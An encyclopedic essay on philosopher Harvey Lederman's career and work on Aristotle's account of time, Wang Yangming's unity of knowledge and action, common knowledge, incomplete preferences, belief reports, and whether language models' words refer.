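# Harvey Lederman: his career and his work on knowledge, language and AI

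## Training, academic posts and work on Aristotle and Wang Yangming

Harvey Lederman is a philosopher who writes on language, knowledge and rational choice, and on the history of Greek and Chinese thought. Philosophers may know him from his papers on common knowledge. A group has common knowledge of something when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Scholars of Chinese philosophy are more likely to know his reading of Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty thinker. Since 2024 he has also written on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. He began with the question of whether the names in their output refer to anything.

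The University of Texas at Austin's *Harvey Lederman* page lists seven fields for him, including philosophy of language, epistemology and decision theory. Philosophy of language studies how words and sentences get their meanings and how names come to stand for things. Epistemology studies what it takes to know something rather than merely believe it, and when a belief is reasonable. Decision theory studies how to choose rationally, especially when the chooser does not know what the outcome will be.

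### Education and posts

Lederman trained first in classics, and his earliest research was on Aristotle's account of time, according to his profile at the University of Texas at Austin's School of Civic Leadership. When he published *Ho Pote On Esti and Coupled Entities* in 2014, he gave his affiliation as Christ Church, Oxford. He thanked Oxford's Clarendon Fund, which supports graduate students, and the Keasbey Memorial Foundation for funding him while he wrote it.

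Lederman was an assistant professor and then a professor at Princeton until 2022. He moved to Texas in January 2023. The philosophy blog Leiter Reports, in *Lederman from Princeton to Texas/Austin*, expected the hire to lift the department to the edge of the American top ten. In 2025 he accepted a senior offer from New York University, starting in 2026-27. The blog predicted in *Lederman from Texas to NYU* that Texas would very likely fall out of the top ten again.

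Lederman has probably started at New York University, since the new academic year has begun, but no page from the university confirms it. Leiter Reports' *Lateral moves/retirements since the 2024 Philosophical Gourmet Report* includes his move among those taking effect in 2026, usually in summer or autumn. The University of Texas still listed him as a professor on 29 July 2026, which is consistent with either an autumn move or a delay.

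### Four Greek words

The 2014 paper is about the four-word phrase *ho pote on esti*, which has troubled Aristotle's readers since antiquity. It occurs seven times in his surviving works, once in a discussion of blood and six times in the *Physics*, where he explains what time is. The words literally mean "what", "ever", "being", "is". Lederman expands the phrase to "whatever is such that, by being that, [the thing] is". So Aristotle uses it to refer to something on which blood, or time, depends, but it is hard to say what that something is and what exactly it explains.

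Lederman's answer starts from an odd class of objects in Aristotle that he calls coupled entities. Coriscus, for example, is a man who happens to be cultured. Besides the man, Aristotle recognises cultured Coriscus, who consists of the man (the "underlier") together with one of his accidental features. If Coriscus forgets everything he has learnt, cultured Coriscus perishes but Coriscus does not. On Lederman's reading, Aristotle similarly thinks of blood as a certain fluid, a mixture of earth and water, coupled with heat. Heat is therefore part of the definition of blood but not of the fluid, which can be cold. This lets Aristotle write without contradiction that blood is hot by definition while the thing "by being which" it is blood is not hot. The phrase refers to the kind of thing that serves as the underlier, here the fluid.

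The second half of the proposal concerns the word "is" at the end, which Lederman reads in a thin sense, as "is a being". Most readers would take it to mean "exists" or "is what it is", but he argues that neither can be right. Suppose blood exists by being the fluid. This sort of explanation is meant to be complete, so for blood to exist would simply be for it to be the fluid. But for blood to exist is, in part, for it to be hot, so being the fluid would include being hot, which Aristotle explicitly denies. "Is what it is" fails for the same reason. Lederman finds the sense "is a being" in the *Metaphysics*, where Aristotle explains that a good thing counts as a being because of the substance it is (the man or the horse, say), with no mention of its goodness.

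Applied to time, the reading starts with a change, such as Socrates' walk from Athens to Thebes, and builds on it in layers. The change coupled with its capacity to be divided into earlier and later stages is what Aristotle calls the before-and-after in change. The before-and-after coupled with a division at one numbered place is a now, and with divisions at two places it is an interval of time. An imagined observer assigns the numbers by counting as the change goes on. She gives higher numbers to later divisions and the same number to divisions she perceives as simultaneous. This lets Lederman explain Aristotle's puzzling remark that the now is always the same and always different. Every now is based on the same kind of thing, the before-and-after in change, but each has its own number. Aristotle compares this to Coriscus in the Lyceum and Coriscus in the marketplace, whom the sophists treated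 as two different things.

Aristotle normally explains whatever is not a substance by relating it to a substance. Colours and sizes, for example, exist as the colours and sizes of bodies. But here he explains time by relating it to change, which is not a substance either. Lederman presents time's relation to change as a new kind of dependence in Aristotle's metaphysics, though he allows that Aristotle may have thought that changes ultimately reduce to changing substances. *Are Kinetic and Temporal Continuities Real for Aristotle?* cites him on this relation in a note on Aristotle's question whether there could be time without minds. Aristotle replies that without a soul to count there would be no number and so no time, except for "whatever" it is by being which time is, if change could occur without soul. Lederman uses that passage to explain the "ever" in "whatever". He thinks Aristotle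 hedges because he is unsure whether change with nothing countable in it would still be change.

Lederman's case is stronger in some places than in others. His argument about blood relies on little beyond the text itself, but for one of the passages on time he has to delete an "is" found in all the manuscripts, following two earlier editors and the evidence of ancient commentaries. He also concedes that the textual support for his full theory of temporal numbers is comparatively thin. The main rival interpretation is Ursula Coope's in *Time for Aristotle*, a book he calls superb but disagrees with on many points. She sees no systematic link between the phrase and the underlier, and she takes the counting of nows as basic, whereas Lederman derives it from the counting of stages in a change. He admits that one line in the *Physics*, in which the soul says the nows are two, favours her view.

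### Wang Yangming and the unity of knowledge and action

In 1508, while Wang Yangming (1472–1529) was in exile at Longchang, in what is now Guizhou, a voice seemed to call out to him in the night. A year later he was teaching the unity of knowledge and action, the doctrine that made him famous. He meant it as more than theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wang Yangming (1472—1529)* summarizes his legacy as the claim that social problems stem from people's failure to understand themselves and their relation to the world.

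Wang Yangming's own students objected that plenty of people know they ought to be filial, that is, to care for and respect their parents, and do nothing about it. Wang answered that such people do not have *genuine* knowledge. The seventeenth-century philosopher Wang Fuzhi thought this changed the subject, writing that what Wang Yangming "calls 'knowledge' is not knowledge". Lederman (2022) sharpens this complaint in *The Introspective Model of Genuine Knowledge in Wang Yangming*, published in the *Philosophical Review*. If "genuine knowledge" just means whatever knowledge comes with action, the doctrine can have no counterexamples, but it is trivial. A defender of the doctrine has to say what genuine knowledge is without mentioning action, and show that it is a better sort of knowledge than the ordinary kind.

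Lederman builds his answer on *liangzhi*, a faculty that, as Wang describes it, resembles conscience. Whenever a person has an inclination, *liangzhi* automatically knows whether it is good or bad. This holds for everyone, however corrupt. Wang says that even a thief's *liangzhi* knows he ought not to be a thief. Because vicious people have this knowledge too, it cannot by itself be genuine knowledge, which Wang reserves for people who are acting well.

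What more does genuine knowledge need? Lederman finds the missing condition in a late work of Wang's, *Questions on the Great Learning*, and reconstructs the argument there as follows:

1. Someone who does not love a good inclination wholeheartedly is turning away from it.
2. Whoever turns away from it takes it to be bad.
3. Whoever takes it to be bad lacks the higher grade of knowledge that it is good.
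4. So a person with the higher grade of knowledge loves the inclination wholeheartedly.

The third step matters most because it describes a defect in the person's *beliefs*. Lederman gives the analogy of a native Chinese speaker who always pronounces "zh" correctly, with the tongue drawn back, but who on reflection comes to believe that the tongue goes against the lower teeth. In a sense she knows how the sound is made and also believes the opposite. A speaker without this false belief is better off as a knower. On this model, a person has genuine knowledge of filial piety when their *liangzhi* knows that an inclination, which is in fact filial, is good, and they do not also believe that it is bad. The definition does not mention action, which is how Lederman answers the charge of triviality.

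Lederman gives the example of a son who, on a hot summer day, feels inclined to stay at home and cool his parents. His *liangzhi* immediately knows that this inclination is good, but he would also like to go hiking in the mountains. On the interpretation that Lederman favours, an inclination is wholehearted only if no other inclination conflicts with it, so the son's wish to cool his parents is not wholehearted. His wish to hike is a way of turning from the good inclination, which for Wang means taking what is good to be bad. The son therefore knows that his inclination is good while also treating it as bad, so his knowledge is not genuine, even if he stays at home all afternoon. If he had no wish to hike, his beliefs and motives would both be free of conflict, and according to Wang he would be acting filially in the full sense.

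On Lederman's model, the doctrine has two unexpected consequences. The first is that genuine knowledge comes last, as an automatic recognition of a mind already in good order, and does nothing to produce the action. Wang understood his Song dynasty predecessors to hold instead that moral knowledge comes first and guides action through deliberation. The second is that, if people always know through *liangzhi* when they are acting wrongly, everyone who willingly acts badly shows weakness of will, because they do what they know to be wrong. Readers often take Wang to deny that weakness of will is possible.

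It is unclear how much of this theory is Wang's and how much is Lederman's. The passage with the four-step argument does not discuss the unity of knowledge and action, and Lederman says he has only circumstantial evidence that its higher grade of knowledge *is* genuine knowledge. Wang also never says that *liangzhi* recognises an inclination as filial, only as good or right. Lederman replies that sensing the goodness of a filial inclination is the most direct contact with filial piety that a person can have. The reply is ingenious, but it relies on something Wang does not say. Lederman states the last link, from a wholehearted inclination to filial action, without defending it in this paper, and says that it will be controversial. Taken literally, it implies that a bedridden son who wants only to cool his parents is already acting filially, which sounds wrong unless having the inclination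 counts as a kind of acting. Lederman makes a good case that the doctrine is more than a stipulation, but he does not try to prove that Wang held every part of the theory that connects knowledge with action.

### Rival readings and the response

Lederman set out to replace the most prominent reading in English, the perceptual reading. It holds that genuine knowledge can consist partly in perceiving the situation, and that the doctrine describes how a virtuous person sees what a situation requires and responds without effort. If a son would gladly cool his parents but doesn't notice that they are hot, the perceptual reading implies that he may lack part of the knowledge itself. On Lederman's reading, noticing matters only because without it no inclination arises for *liangzhi* to judge.

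The best evidence for the perceptual reading is Wang's remark that genuine knowledge and action are "like loving lovely sights and hating hateful odors", a quotation from the classic *Great Learning*. Seeing and smelling are ways of perceiving one's surroundings. But the Chinese word *ru*, translated here as "like", can introduce either an example or a comparison, and Lederman argues for a comparison. He cites a letter in which Wang scolds a correspondent for dwelling on the lovely sights and accuses him of mistaking the finger for the moon it points at. The letter is strong evidence, but in it Wang is explaining the word "wholehearted", so Lederman has to infer that Wang would have said the same about genuine knowledge. In a companion paper, *Conceptions of Genuine Knowledge in Wang Yangming*, Lederman compares the rival models at more length and prefers his own "on balance".

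Philip J. Ivanhoe of Georgetown University, one of the scholars to whom Lederman attributes the perceptual view, published a critique of the introspective model in 2022. He assessed it alongside the perceptual model and a third model, which puts spontaneous response at the heart of Wang's philosophy. Ivanhoe had earlier commented in detail on drafts of Lederman's papers. In *Response to Ivanhoe*, Lederman (2022) thanked him for his help in avoiding many errors, then defended his own position. A different objection, which appeared in 2024, is to the whole style of interpretation, on the grounds that Wang's teaching was for practical use and that treating it as a theory of the truth about knowledge and action reduces it to something else.

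That objection was a reply to another of Lederman's papers, on the word "unity". There he argues that Wang's claim was roughly that a person has knowledge in its original, uncorrupted condition if and only if they have action in that condition too, not that knowledge and action are the same thing. The paper won the 2022 best essay award of *Dao*, a journal of comparative philosophy. According to Warp, Weft, and Way's *Announcement of 2022 Dao Annual Best Essay Award*, a committee nominates three essays from the year, and the editorial board votes on them, leaving out any member who wrote one. In its citation, *Dao* praised the essay for "painstakingly examining the relevant passages" and noted that scholars had more often assumed the meaning of "unity" than explained it.

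*Action Just Is Knowledge* (2025) rejects the choice between identity and correspondence. It offers an "enactive" reading, on which mind, body and world form a single whole and knowing is something a person does within it. The article presents this reading as a complement to the introspective model, but the two differ on whether the world outside the mind has any part in genuine knowledge, the same question that divides Lederman from the perceptual school. At the end of the companion paper, Lederman asks how far Wang, whose views survive largely in letters and recorded conversations, held a systematic theory of genuine knowledge at all.

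## Common knowledge and incomplete preferences

Suppose every student in a class has heard separately that the teacher will be late. All of them know it, but each may think she is the only one. Once somebody says it out loud, it becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Theorists call these steps levels of mutual knowledge.

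The higher levels can affect what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a barbecue at which two diners have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces. Both diners already knew that someone was messy, yet the announcement helps them. When nobody moves at the first ring, each can reason that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce and wiped her own face at once. Both diners then wipe their faces at the second ring.

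Economists often assume that the players in a game have common knowledge of the payoffs and of one another's rationality. Linguists have used common knowledge to describe the shared background that speakers rely on in conversation. Computer scientists have proved that machines in certain message-passing systems cannot coordinate without it. In a handbook article, *Common Knowledge* (2017), Lederman adds conventions, social norms and innuendo to the list. In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Scott Aaronson retells Steven Pinker's account of one innuendo, the invitation to come upstairs and see some etchings. Both people know what it means, and each probably knows that the other knows, but the euphemism keeps this from becoming common knowledge and leaves them some deniability.

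### The sailboat argument

In *Uncommon Knowledge* (2017), Lederman argues that people probably never have common knowledge of anything. He starts from what he calls public information, which is out in the open between people, like a street carnival that two friends are watching together. Many theorists have explained publicity by common knowledge. Others have held only that ideal reasoners, if it were public among them that they were ideal, would have common knowledge of whatever else was public. Lederman attacks this weaker claim, so pointing out that real people have limited minds does not answer his argument. He also rejects the familiar objection that nobody could know infinitely many things. He knows, for example, that there is not exactly one unicorn, that there are not exactly two, and so on.

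His counterexample is a game show. Roman and Columba, two ideal reasoners, can see each other's faces and the middle of the stage. The hosts show them a toy boat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with another boat that they have picked at random from a range of sizes. If the new mast is taller and both players press their buttons, each wins $1,000. A player who presses alone, or when the mast is not taller, pays $100. Today's mast is 300 cm tall. It is obviously taller than the first one, and this is surely public. Before the game, the hosts also taught both players the relevant facts about eyesight. On the theory that Lederman is attacking, the players therefore commonly know all of the following:

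1. Each player draws whatever logical consequences the argument needs.
2. If the mast looks a certain height to one player, that player cannot rule out that it is exactly that height.
3. If the mast looks a certain height to one player, that player cannot rule out that it looks 3% shorter to the other.

The 3% figure is an estimate of the difference in height that people can judge correctly 80% of the time, and it roughly matches laboratory measurements. Being right 80% of the time is not enough for knowledge, just as nobody knows that a coin with an 80% chance of landing heads will land heads. The argument works with any percentage above zero.

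Say the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. He can't rule out that it looks 291 cm tall to Columba. If it did, she couldn't rule out that it looked about 282 cm tall to him. Roman knows this about her, so for all he knows, for all she knows, it looks about 282 cm tall to him. Each further step adds another "for all she knows" or "for all he knows" and reduces the height by another 3%. After 37 steps the height is 97.2 cm, which is less than the toy's. One more step takes the argument from how tall the mast looks to how tall it is. So the players lack 38th-level mutual knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, and therefore they do not commonly know it.

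Lederman's argument assumes only that people cannot see exactly how things look to somebody else. It works even if both players are sure of their own minds. A similar argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, by contrast, limits what people know about their own knowledge.

The argument extends beyond heights. If the players also allow for small differences in width, curvature and colour, then after enough steps the boat might look like a sheet of canvas on a pole, and Roman himself might look like a rock. Rocks know nothing, so at some level the players no longer mutually know that Roman knows anything, and at the next level they mutually know nothing at all. Lederman admits that this version needs demanding assumptions about what is public. He thinks it casts doubt on common knowledge in general but does not prove that nobody has it.

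### Which step to reject

Daniel Immerman rejects the premise about the other player's view. In his 2021 reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, he argues that people often know of gaps in the range of possibilities. If Roman and Columba knew that thieves had taken every mast between 100 and 300 cm, they would not consider the heights in between, and the chain could not descend through them. This doesn't affect the original game show, where the hosts choose from boats of various sizes, and a single case is enough to refute a claim about all possible ideal reasoners. But it weakens the suggestion that nobody ever has common knowledge, since background knowledge may well exclude some of the appearances between a man and a rock. Lederman had anticipated part of this objection. He thinks some tiny variation in appearances would remain even after people had taken account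 of everything they knew. That is plausible, but he doesn't show that the variation would let the chain cross every gap.

Jennifer Nagel objects to the definition instead. In *Common knowledge and its limits* (2024), she agrees that common knowledge does not consist of infinitely many layers of individual knowledge, but she thinks the definition fails to capture a real phenomenon. On her account a group can itself be a knower, somewhat as a person who both sees and touches a metal bar judges its width better than by either sense alone. She thinks a pair in conversation knows something once the speaker puts it forward and the listener accepts it with a nod or an "okay". Lederman had doubted that overhearing talk and strolling past a carnival have any interesting psychology in common. Nagel replies that an eavesdropper does not share a secret with the people discussing it, so interaction must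 matter. This is a good point against his examples, though one can accept it without believing that pairs of people have minds of their own. Lederman's account of coordination also gives a role to people checking each other's eyes.

A third response keeps the premises and uses the philosopher David Lewis's definition of common knowledge, which is based on shared reasons to believe. In *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, Bozdag and Roy (2025) accept that Roman and Columba cannot rule out ever shorter masts, but point out that a person can have good reason to believe something without being able to rule out the opposite. So the players may have reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm, reason to believe that they both have such reason, and so on, even though the chain of possibilities extends below 100 cm. This reconciles the publicity of the mast's height with Lederman's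 result, but Bozdag and Roy simply assume that the shared scene on stage gives the players reasons of the right kind.

None of these replies shows that the players have common knowledge in the layered sense. Daniel Greco thinks that giving up common knowledge would deprive social scientists of every explanation that appeals to it. Lederman answers that the models used in those explanations are poorly confirmed and became popular because they yield elegant results. He still has to explain how people manage to coordinate.

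### Two generals and a broken mail server

Two generals are camped on separate hilltops above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will suffer a catastrophic defeat. They can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp. When North's first message arrives, North does not know that it has. South can confirm, but then South does not know whether the confirmation arrived. However many messages get through, the sender of the last one is left in doubt, so the generals never reach common belief that they will attack. (Common belief has the same layers as common knowledge, with "believes" in place of "knows".)

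In simple mathematical models, such generals never attack. Lederman finds this absurd in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2017), where he imagines the generals telling their queen, "with only seventeen messages, we just weren't ready to attack". In experiments on close variants of the problem, many people go ahead after a few messages.

Lederman attributes the paradox to the assumption that the generals have common belief in their rationality. A rational general attacks only if he believes that the other will, so if both attack, both believe that both will attack. If they also believe each other to be rational, both believe that both believe this, and common belief in rationality extends the reasoning to every level. Without that common belief, the reasoning stops at some level. Suppose the generals have never met, and each fears that the other may be a fanatic who would attack regardless,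 and that the other has the same fear about him. After exchanging a few notes about their motives, they may each believe that the other is rational and still lack some higher level of that belief. Lederman constructs models in which such generals rationally attack. If they are instead assumed to have common belief in their rationality, they again cannot rationally attack, but he sees no paradox in that, because the intuition was that attacking could be rational for someone, and people do not generally have such common belief.

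The electronic mail game, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989, has a similar structure but uses exact probabilities. In the version Lederman discusses, two players, Row and Column, choose between a safe action A, which always yields 0, and a risky action B. A fair coin toss determines which of two games they play. In the bad game, a player who chooses B always loses 2. In the good game, B yields 1 for each player if both choose it, but a player who chooses it alone loses 2. Only Row learns which game it is. If it is the good one, his computer sends Column a message, her computer replies automatically, his replies to the reply, and so on. Each message has a small probability *e* of getting lost.

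A player whose last message gets no reply has two possibilities to consider. The message may have got lost, with probability *e*, or it may have arrived and the reply got lost, with probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The probability that her own message got lost is therefore

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1/(2 − *e*),

which is always a little more than one half. If *e* is 1/10, it is 10/19.

Suppose it is common knowledge that both players are rational. If Row sends nothing, he knows that the game is bad and chooses A. If Column receives nothing, she gives the bad game a probability of 10/11. B would then give her at best (10/11 × −2) + (1/11 × 1) = −19/11, so she chooses A too. If Row has sent one message and heard nothing back, the 10/19 probability is that his message got lost, in which case Column chooses A. Even if he were sure that she would choose B otherwise, B would give him only (10/19 ×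 −2) + (9/19 × 1) = −11/19. So he chooses A, although he knows that the game is good. If Column has sent one reply and heard nothing further, she thinks Row is probably in that position, so she chooses A as well. The same reasoning applies however many messages are sent.

It fails if the players are not certain that they are rational, certain that they are certain of this, and so on. In Lederman's model, one possible Row irrationally chooses B after a single message. One possible Column thinks it 60% likely that she is playing against him. If she has sent one reply, her expected gain from B is 7/19, so B is rational for her. Other players who think they may be facing her then have reason to choose B too. Two rational players, each certain that the other is rational, can coordinate on B once each has sent two messages. Sixty per cent is a high probability, but the result still holds if the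 irrational player is moved any finite number of steps away.

Lederman compares common knowledge of rationality to treating objects as points in classical physics. The assumption makes the calculations manageable and often gives the right answer, but an engineer should not infer that bridges have no length. Some laboratory evidence supports him, since models in which people reason only a few steps ahead fit behaviour in these games better. He grants that the data do not prove which assumption is at fault, and the proof about the generals also depends on other assumptions, such as common knowledge that the generals combine their beliefs correctly. Thomason disputes Lederman's use of a commonsense notion of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomason would rather look at how people deliberate and come to share attitudes.

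According to Lederman, Roman knows from experience that Columba will press her button. People who have both looked at an object, and checked that the other was looking too, generally do their part when the object's features make it obvious what would be best for both. Roman has seen this happen often enough to know what to expect in a new case, much as he can manage an unfamiliar doorknob after turning many others. If he knows that she will press, he should press too, and he doesn't have to work out what she knows about what he knows.

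### Agreeing to disagree

The economist Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem also relies on common knowledge. Suppose that two people start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. If they have common knowledge of the probability each now gives to some event, those probabilities must be equal, so they cannot "agree to disagree". Roughly, if a colleague started with the same probabilities as you and now thinks rain much less likely than you do, her opinion is evidence that she has seen something you have not, and you should take her opinion into account.

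Lederman devoted a chapter of his Oxford dissertation, also titled *Uncommon Knowledge*, to the background assumptions in the standard models of the theorem. As he notes in his paper on the generals, anything true in every situation such a model includes is automatically common knowledge. So a theorist who builds a model in which both people always start from the same probabilities and revise them correctly has also assumed that this is common knowledge between them, an assumption missing from the usual statement of the theorem. Lederman has given examples in which one of these hidden assumptions is weakened and two people with the same starting probabilities end up with different ones, even though they commonly know what each other's probabilities are.

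### Marbles and matchsticks

Theorists of rational choice usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that of any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2024), Lederman considers someone whose preferences are incomplete. Mira has five marbles and five matchsticks and loves both, for different reasons. If someone offers her four matchsticks for two marbles, she prefers neither to trade nor to refuse. She isn't indifferent either, because then adding a fifth matchstick to the offer would make her prefer the trade, and it doesn't. The same is true if someone offers her four marbles for two matchsticks.

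Someone then offers her a coin toss between those two trades. Lederman calls this gamble the Hard Game. The table compares it with keeping what she has and with two other gambles that he uses to raise problems.

| Option | Possible changes to Mira's collection, all equally likely |
|---|---|
| Keep what she has | None |
| Hard Game | +4 matchsticks and −2 marbles; −2 matchsticks and +4 marbles |
| Die Roll | +4 matchsticks; −4 matchsticks; +4 marbles; −4 marbles |
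| Improved Die Roll | +4 matchsticks; −4 matchsticks and +4 marbles; +4 marbles; −4 marbles and +4 matchsticks |

Should Mira prefer the Hard Game to what she has? On average it yields one extra matchstick and one extra marble, which she would happily take as a gift, but she would not prefer either of its prizes to what she has. Under Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance, anyone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some prize in the first to some prize in the second. Mira doesn't enjoy gambling for its own sake, so without a preference for a prize, nothing seems to explain a preference for the game.

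Two weaker principles together create the same conflict, so Lederman can't resolve it just by no longer relying on averages when a gamble mixes marbles with matchsticks. The first principle concerns gambles over marbles alone or matchsticks alone. Mira is neutral about risk and values each additional marble as much as the last, and likewise each additional matchstick, so she should be indifferent between any such gamble and its average. The second is Independence, a standard axiom of decision theory. It implies that if Mira is indifferent between two gambles, she should remain indifferent when each is mixed, in the same proportions, with a third.

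By these principles, Mira should be indifferent between what she has and an even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks, and the same goes for marbles. The Die Roll is a mixture of these two gambles, so she should be indifferent between it and what she has. The Improved Die Roll adds four marbles to the outcome where she loses matchsticks and four matchsticks to the outcome where she loses marbles, so she should prefer it to what she has. Two of its outcomes give her four extra matchsticks, with either no change in marbles or a loss of four, for an average loss of two. The other two give her four extra marbles and an average loss of two matchsticks. Replacing each pair with its average produces the Hard Game, so Mira should prefer the Hard Game to what she has, contrary to Negative Dominance.

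Lederman's proposed theory keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence. In a more technical paper, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), he proves that the two conflict whenever preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. For complete preferences, Negative Dominance holds and the conflict does not arise. The last step of the derivation is a natural one to reject, because the Improved Die Roll offers some prizes that Mira definitely prefers, such as four free matchsticks, and the Hard Game offers none. But anyone who rejects it must accept that Mira would be indifferent to each replacement on its own and yet care when both happen inside a larger gamble.

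One rival answer is to drop Negative Dominance and let Mira prefer the Hard Game. Lederman finds this bizarre, since she would be unable to decide among the two trades and her present collection, but would have a clear preference if a coin flip determined the trade. A defender could reply that the derivation explains the preference.

Lederman has also helped make the case for blaming incompleteness itself. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue against the idea that some outcomes are incomparable in value. They show that, given plausible background assumptions, if some outcomes are incomparable, then a weak form of Negative Dominance conflicts with the principle that a gamble is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

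Lederman and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves have also written on how to compare one person's well-being with another's, which is difficult if being well off consists in getting what one prefers. They examined a proposal, going back to the economist John Harsanyi, that relies on people's preferences between whole lives, where a life includes the tastes of the person living it. They concluded that such preferences make sense but are not a promising basis for the comparisons.

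## Belief, names and whether language models refer

Lederman has also worked on the sentences people use to report what somebody believes, knows or wants. Philosophers call believing, knowing and wanting propositional attitudes, because each is directed at a proposition, something that can be true or false. In 1892, Gottlob Frege posed the best-known puzzle about these reports. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, theorists have been trying to deal with it ever since.

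### Plato and the planet Venus

"Hesperus" is an old name for Venus as it appears in the evening, and "Phosphorus" is the name for it in the morning. Suppose Plato pointed at the planet every night and said that Hesperus was visible but Phosphorus never was. Then "Plato believed that Hesperus was visible in the evening" seems true, and the same sentence with "Phosphorus" seems false. Yet both names stand for one planet, so it is hard to see how swapping them could change whether the sentence is true.

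Russellians hold that a name contributes only the thing it names to the meaning of a sentence. On this view the two reports have the same meaning, and Russellians have to explain why they seem to differ. Fregeans hold that a name also has a sense, roughly a way of thinking about the thing. They say that a name inside a belief report stands for its sense, so the two reports are about different things and one can be true while the other is false.

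Lederman and the philosopher Jeremy Goodman have defended a Russellian answer. In *Perspectivism*, they say they think ordinary uses of "Lois knows that Superman flies, but she doesn't know that Clark flies" are true because the context shifts halfway through the sentence. They admit that the theory would be untenable if such shifts were unconstrained. They have also argued that the Fregean answer fails to protect Leibniz's Law, the principle that two names for the same thing are interchangeable in any true statement. In *Frege and saving substitution*, Pickel and Rabern reply that the Fregean strategy works and that the argument against it fails.

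*Fine-grained semantics for attitude reports* (Lederman 2021) explores a non-Russellian theory. Lederman starts from a problem for the most prominent Russellian theory in linguistics (Percus and Sauerland 2003). On that theory, each conversation makes certain descriptions of Venus salient, such as "the planet visible in the evening". A report that Plato believes something about Venus is true if he believes it under one of those descriptions. This explains the first pair of sentences, but it has trouble with "Plato did not believe that Hesperus was Phosphorus".

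The theory has a problem because it allows the same description for both names. Plato surely believed that the planet visible in the evening was the planet visible in the evening. So "Plato believed that Hesperus was Phosphorus" is true whenever at least one description is salient in the conversation, and its negation is true only when none is. But in that case, "Plato did not believe that Athens was a city" would also be true.

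Lederman's alternative is to give the two names different semantic values, *h* and *p*, which one can picture as two ways of thinking about the planet. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true in a world if *h* and *p* belong to the same object there. Plato believes it if it is true in every world compatible with his beliefs. Lederman illustrates this with a model containing just two worlds:

- In the actual world, *h* and *p* belong to the same object.
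- In the other world, they belong to different objects. This is the only world compatible with Plato's beliefs.

Plato therefore does not believe that Hesperus is Phosphorus. He still believes that Hesperus is Hesperus, because in every world *h* belongs to the same object as *h*.

This solution has drawbacks. The second world is impossible, because Venus could not have been two planets, and "is" no longer expresses strict identity between semantic values. The solution also complicates counting. Interior planets are those closer to the sun than the earth is. If Venus is the only one visible this evening, "At least two interior planets are visible in the evening" should be false, but *h* and *p* would count as two. Lederman therefore restricts words like "two" and "every" so that each object has exactly one value standing in for it.

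That restriction creates another problem. John has two photographs of Anna, who is Italian, and two of Beau, who is French, and he thinks they show four different people. He says one photograph of Beau shows a French person and the other three show Italians. "Someone John thinks is French is French" sounds true, while "Everyone John thinks is Italian is Italian" sounds false. But if only one photograph can stand in for Beau, the sentences are either both true or both false, depending on which photograph is used.

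In his full theory, Lederman solves this by borrowing from Percus and Sauerland. Context permits exchanging one value for another that belongs to the same object, so Beau can count both as someone John thinks is French and as someone John thinks is Italian. The permitted exchanges can vary from person to person. Suppose Eve knows that Hesperus is a planet but thinks Phosphorus is a star, and Dawn has it the other way round. If both discover their mistakes at noon, it seems true that at noon Eve and Dawn learned that Venus is not a star, although Eve learned this about Phosphorus and Dawn learned it about Hesperus.

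The result handles a wide range of sentences, but Lederman doesn't explain why a conversation makes some exchanges available and not others. He points out that the rival theory doesn't either. He also describes a Russellian theory that gets the Plato sentence right by using separate stocks of descriptions for the first and second names. He rejects it mainly because it makes too much depend on the order of the names. In a note, he adds that he is open to the idea that sentences like the one about Plato are never true, which would remove the original problem.

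### The move to Austin

Leiter Reports announced in August 2022 that Lederman had accepted a job at Texas. He started there a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In his 2025 essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, he dates his dread about the automation of work to ChatGPT's release.

Lederman wrote his first paper on language models with Kyle Mahowald, a linguist at Texas. Two of the people they thank for reading drafts had also been involved in Lederman's 2021 paper. Josh Dever, a philosopher at Texas, was the journal editor for that paper, and in the same year published a book with Herman Cappelen on how the output of AI systems could have meaning. Matthew Mandelkern commented on the 2021 paper and later wrote with Tal Linzen about whether language models refer. Lederman and Mahowald also thank the Texas linguists Katrin Erk and David Beaver, a graduate seminar at Austin,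 and Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the idea that language models understand language, for a discussion on Twitter. On The Gradient's podcast, Lederman discussed both propositional attitudes and how a model's utterances could refer.

### Photocopiers, random words and chatbots

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has described language models as a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call their version of this view bibliotechnism. Bibliotechnists hold that language models are tools for passing on human text and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. The paper first defends bibliotechnism and then raises a problem for it. It first appeared in January 2024, and a computational linguistics journal published a revised version that September.

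When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. The same word on a photocopy of her page also refers to him, even if nobody meant to make the copy. Lederman and Mahowald call the meaning of the biographer's word basic and the meaning of the photocopied word derivative. By their definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning. If bibliotechnism is true, a language model's text can have only derivative meaning. But models constantly produce sentences that nobody has written before, so a defender of bibliotechnism has to explain what those sentences derive their meaning from.

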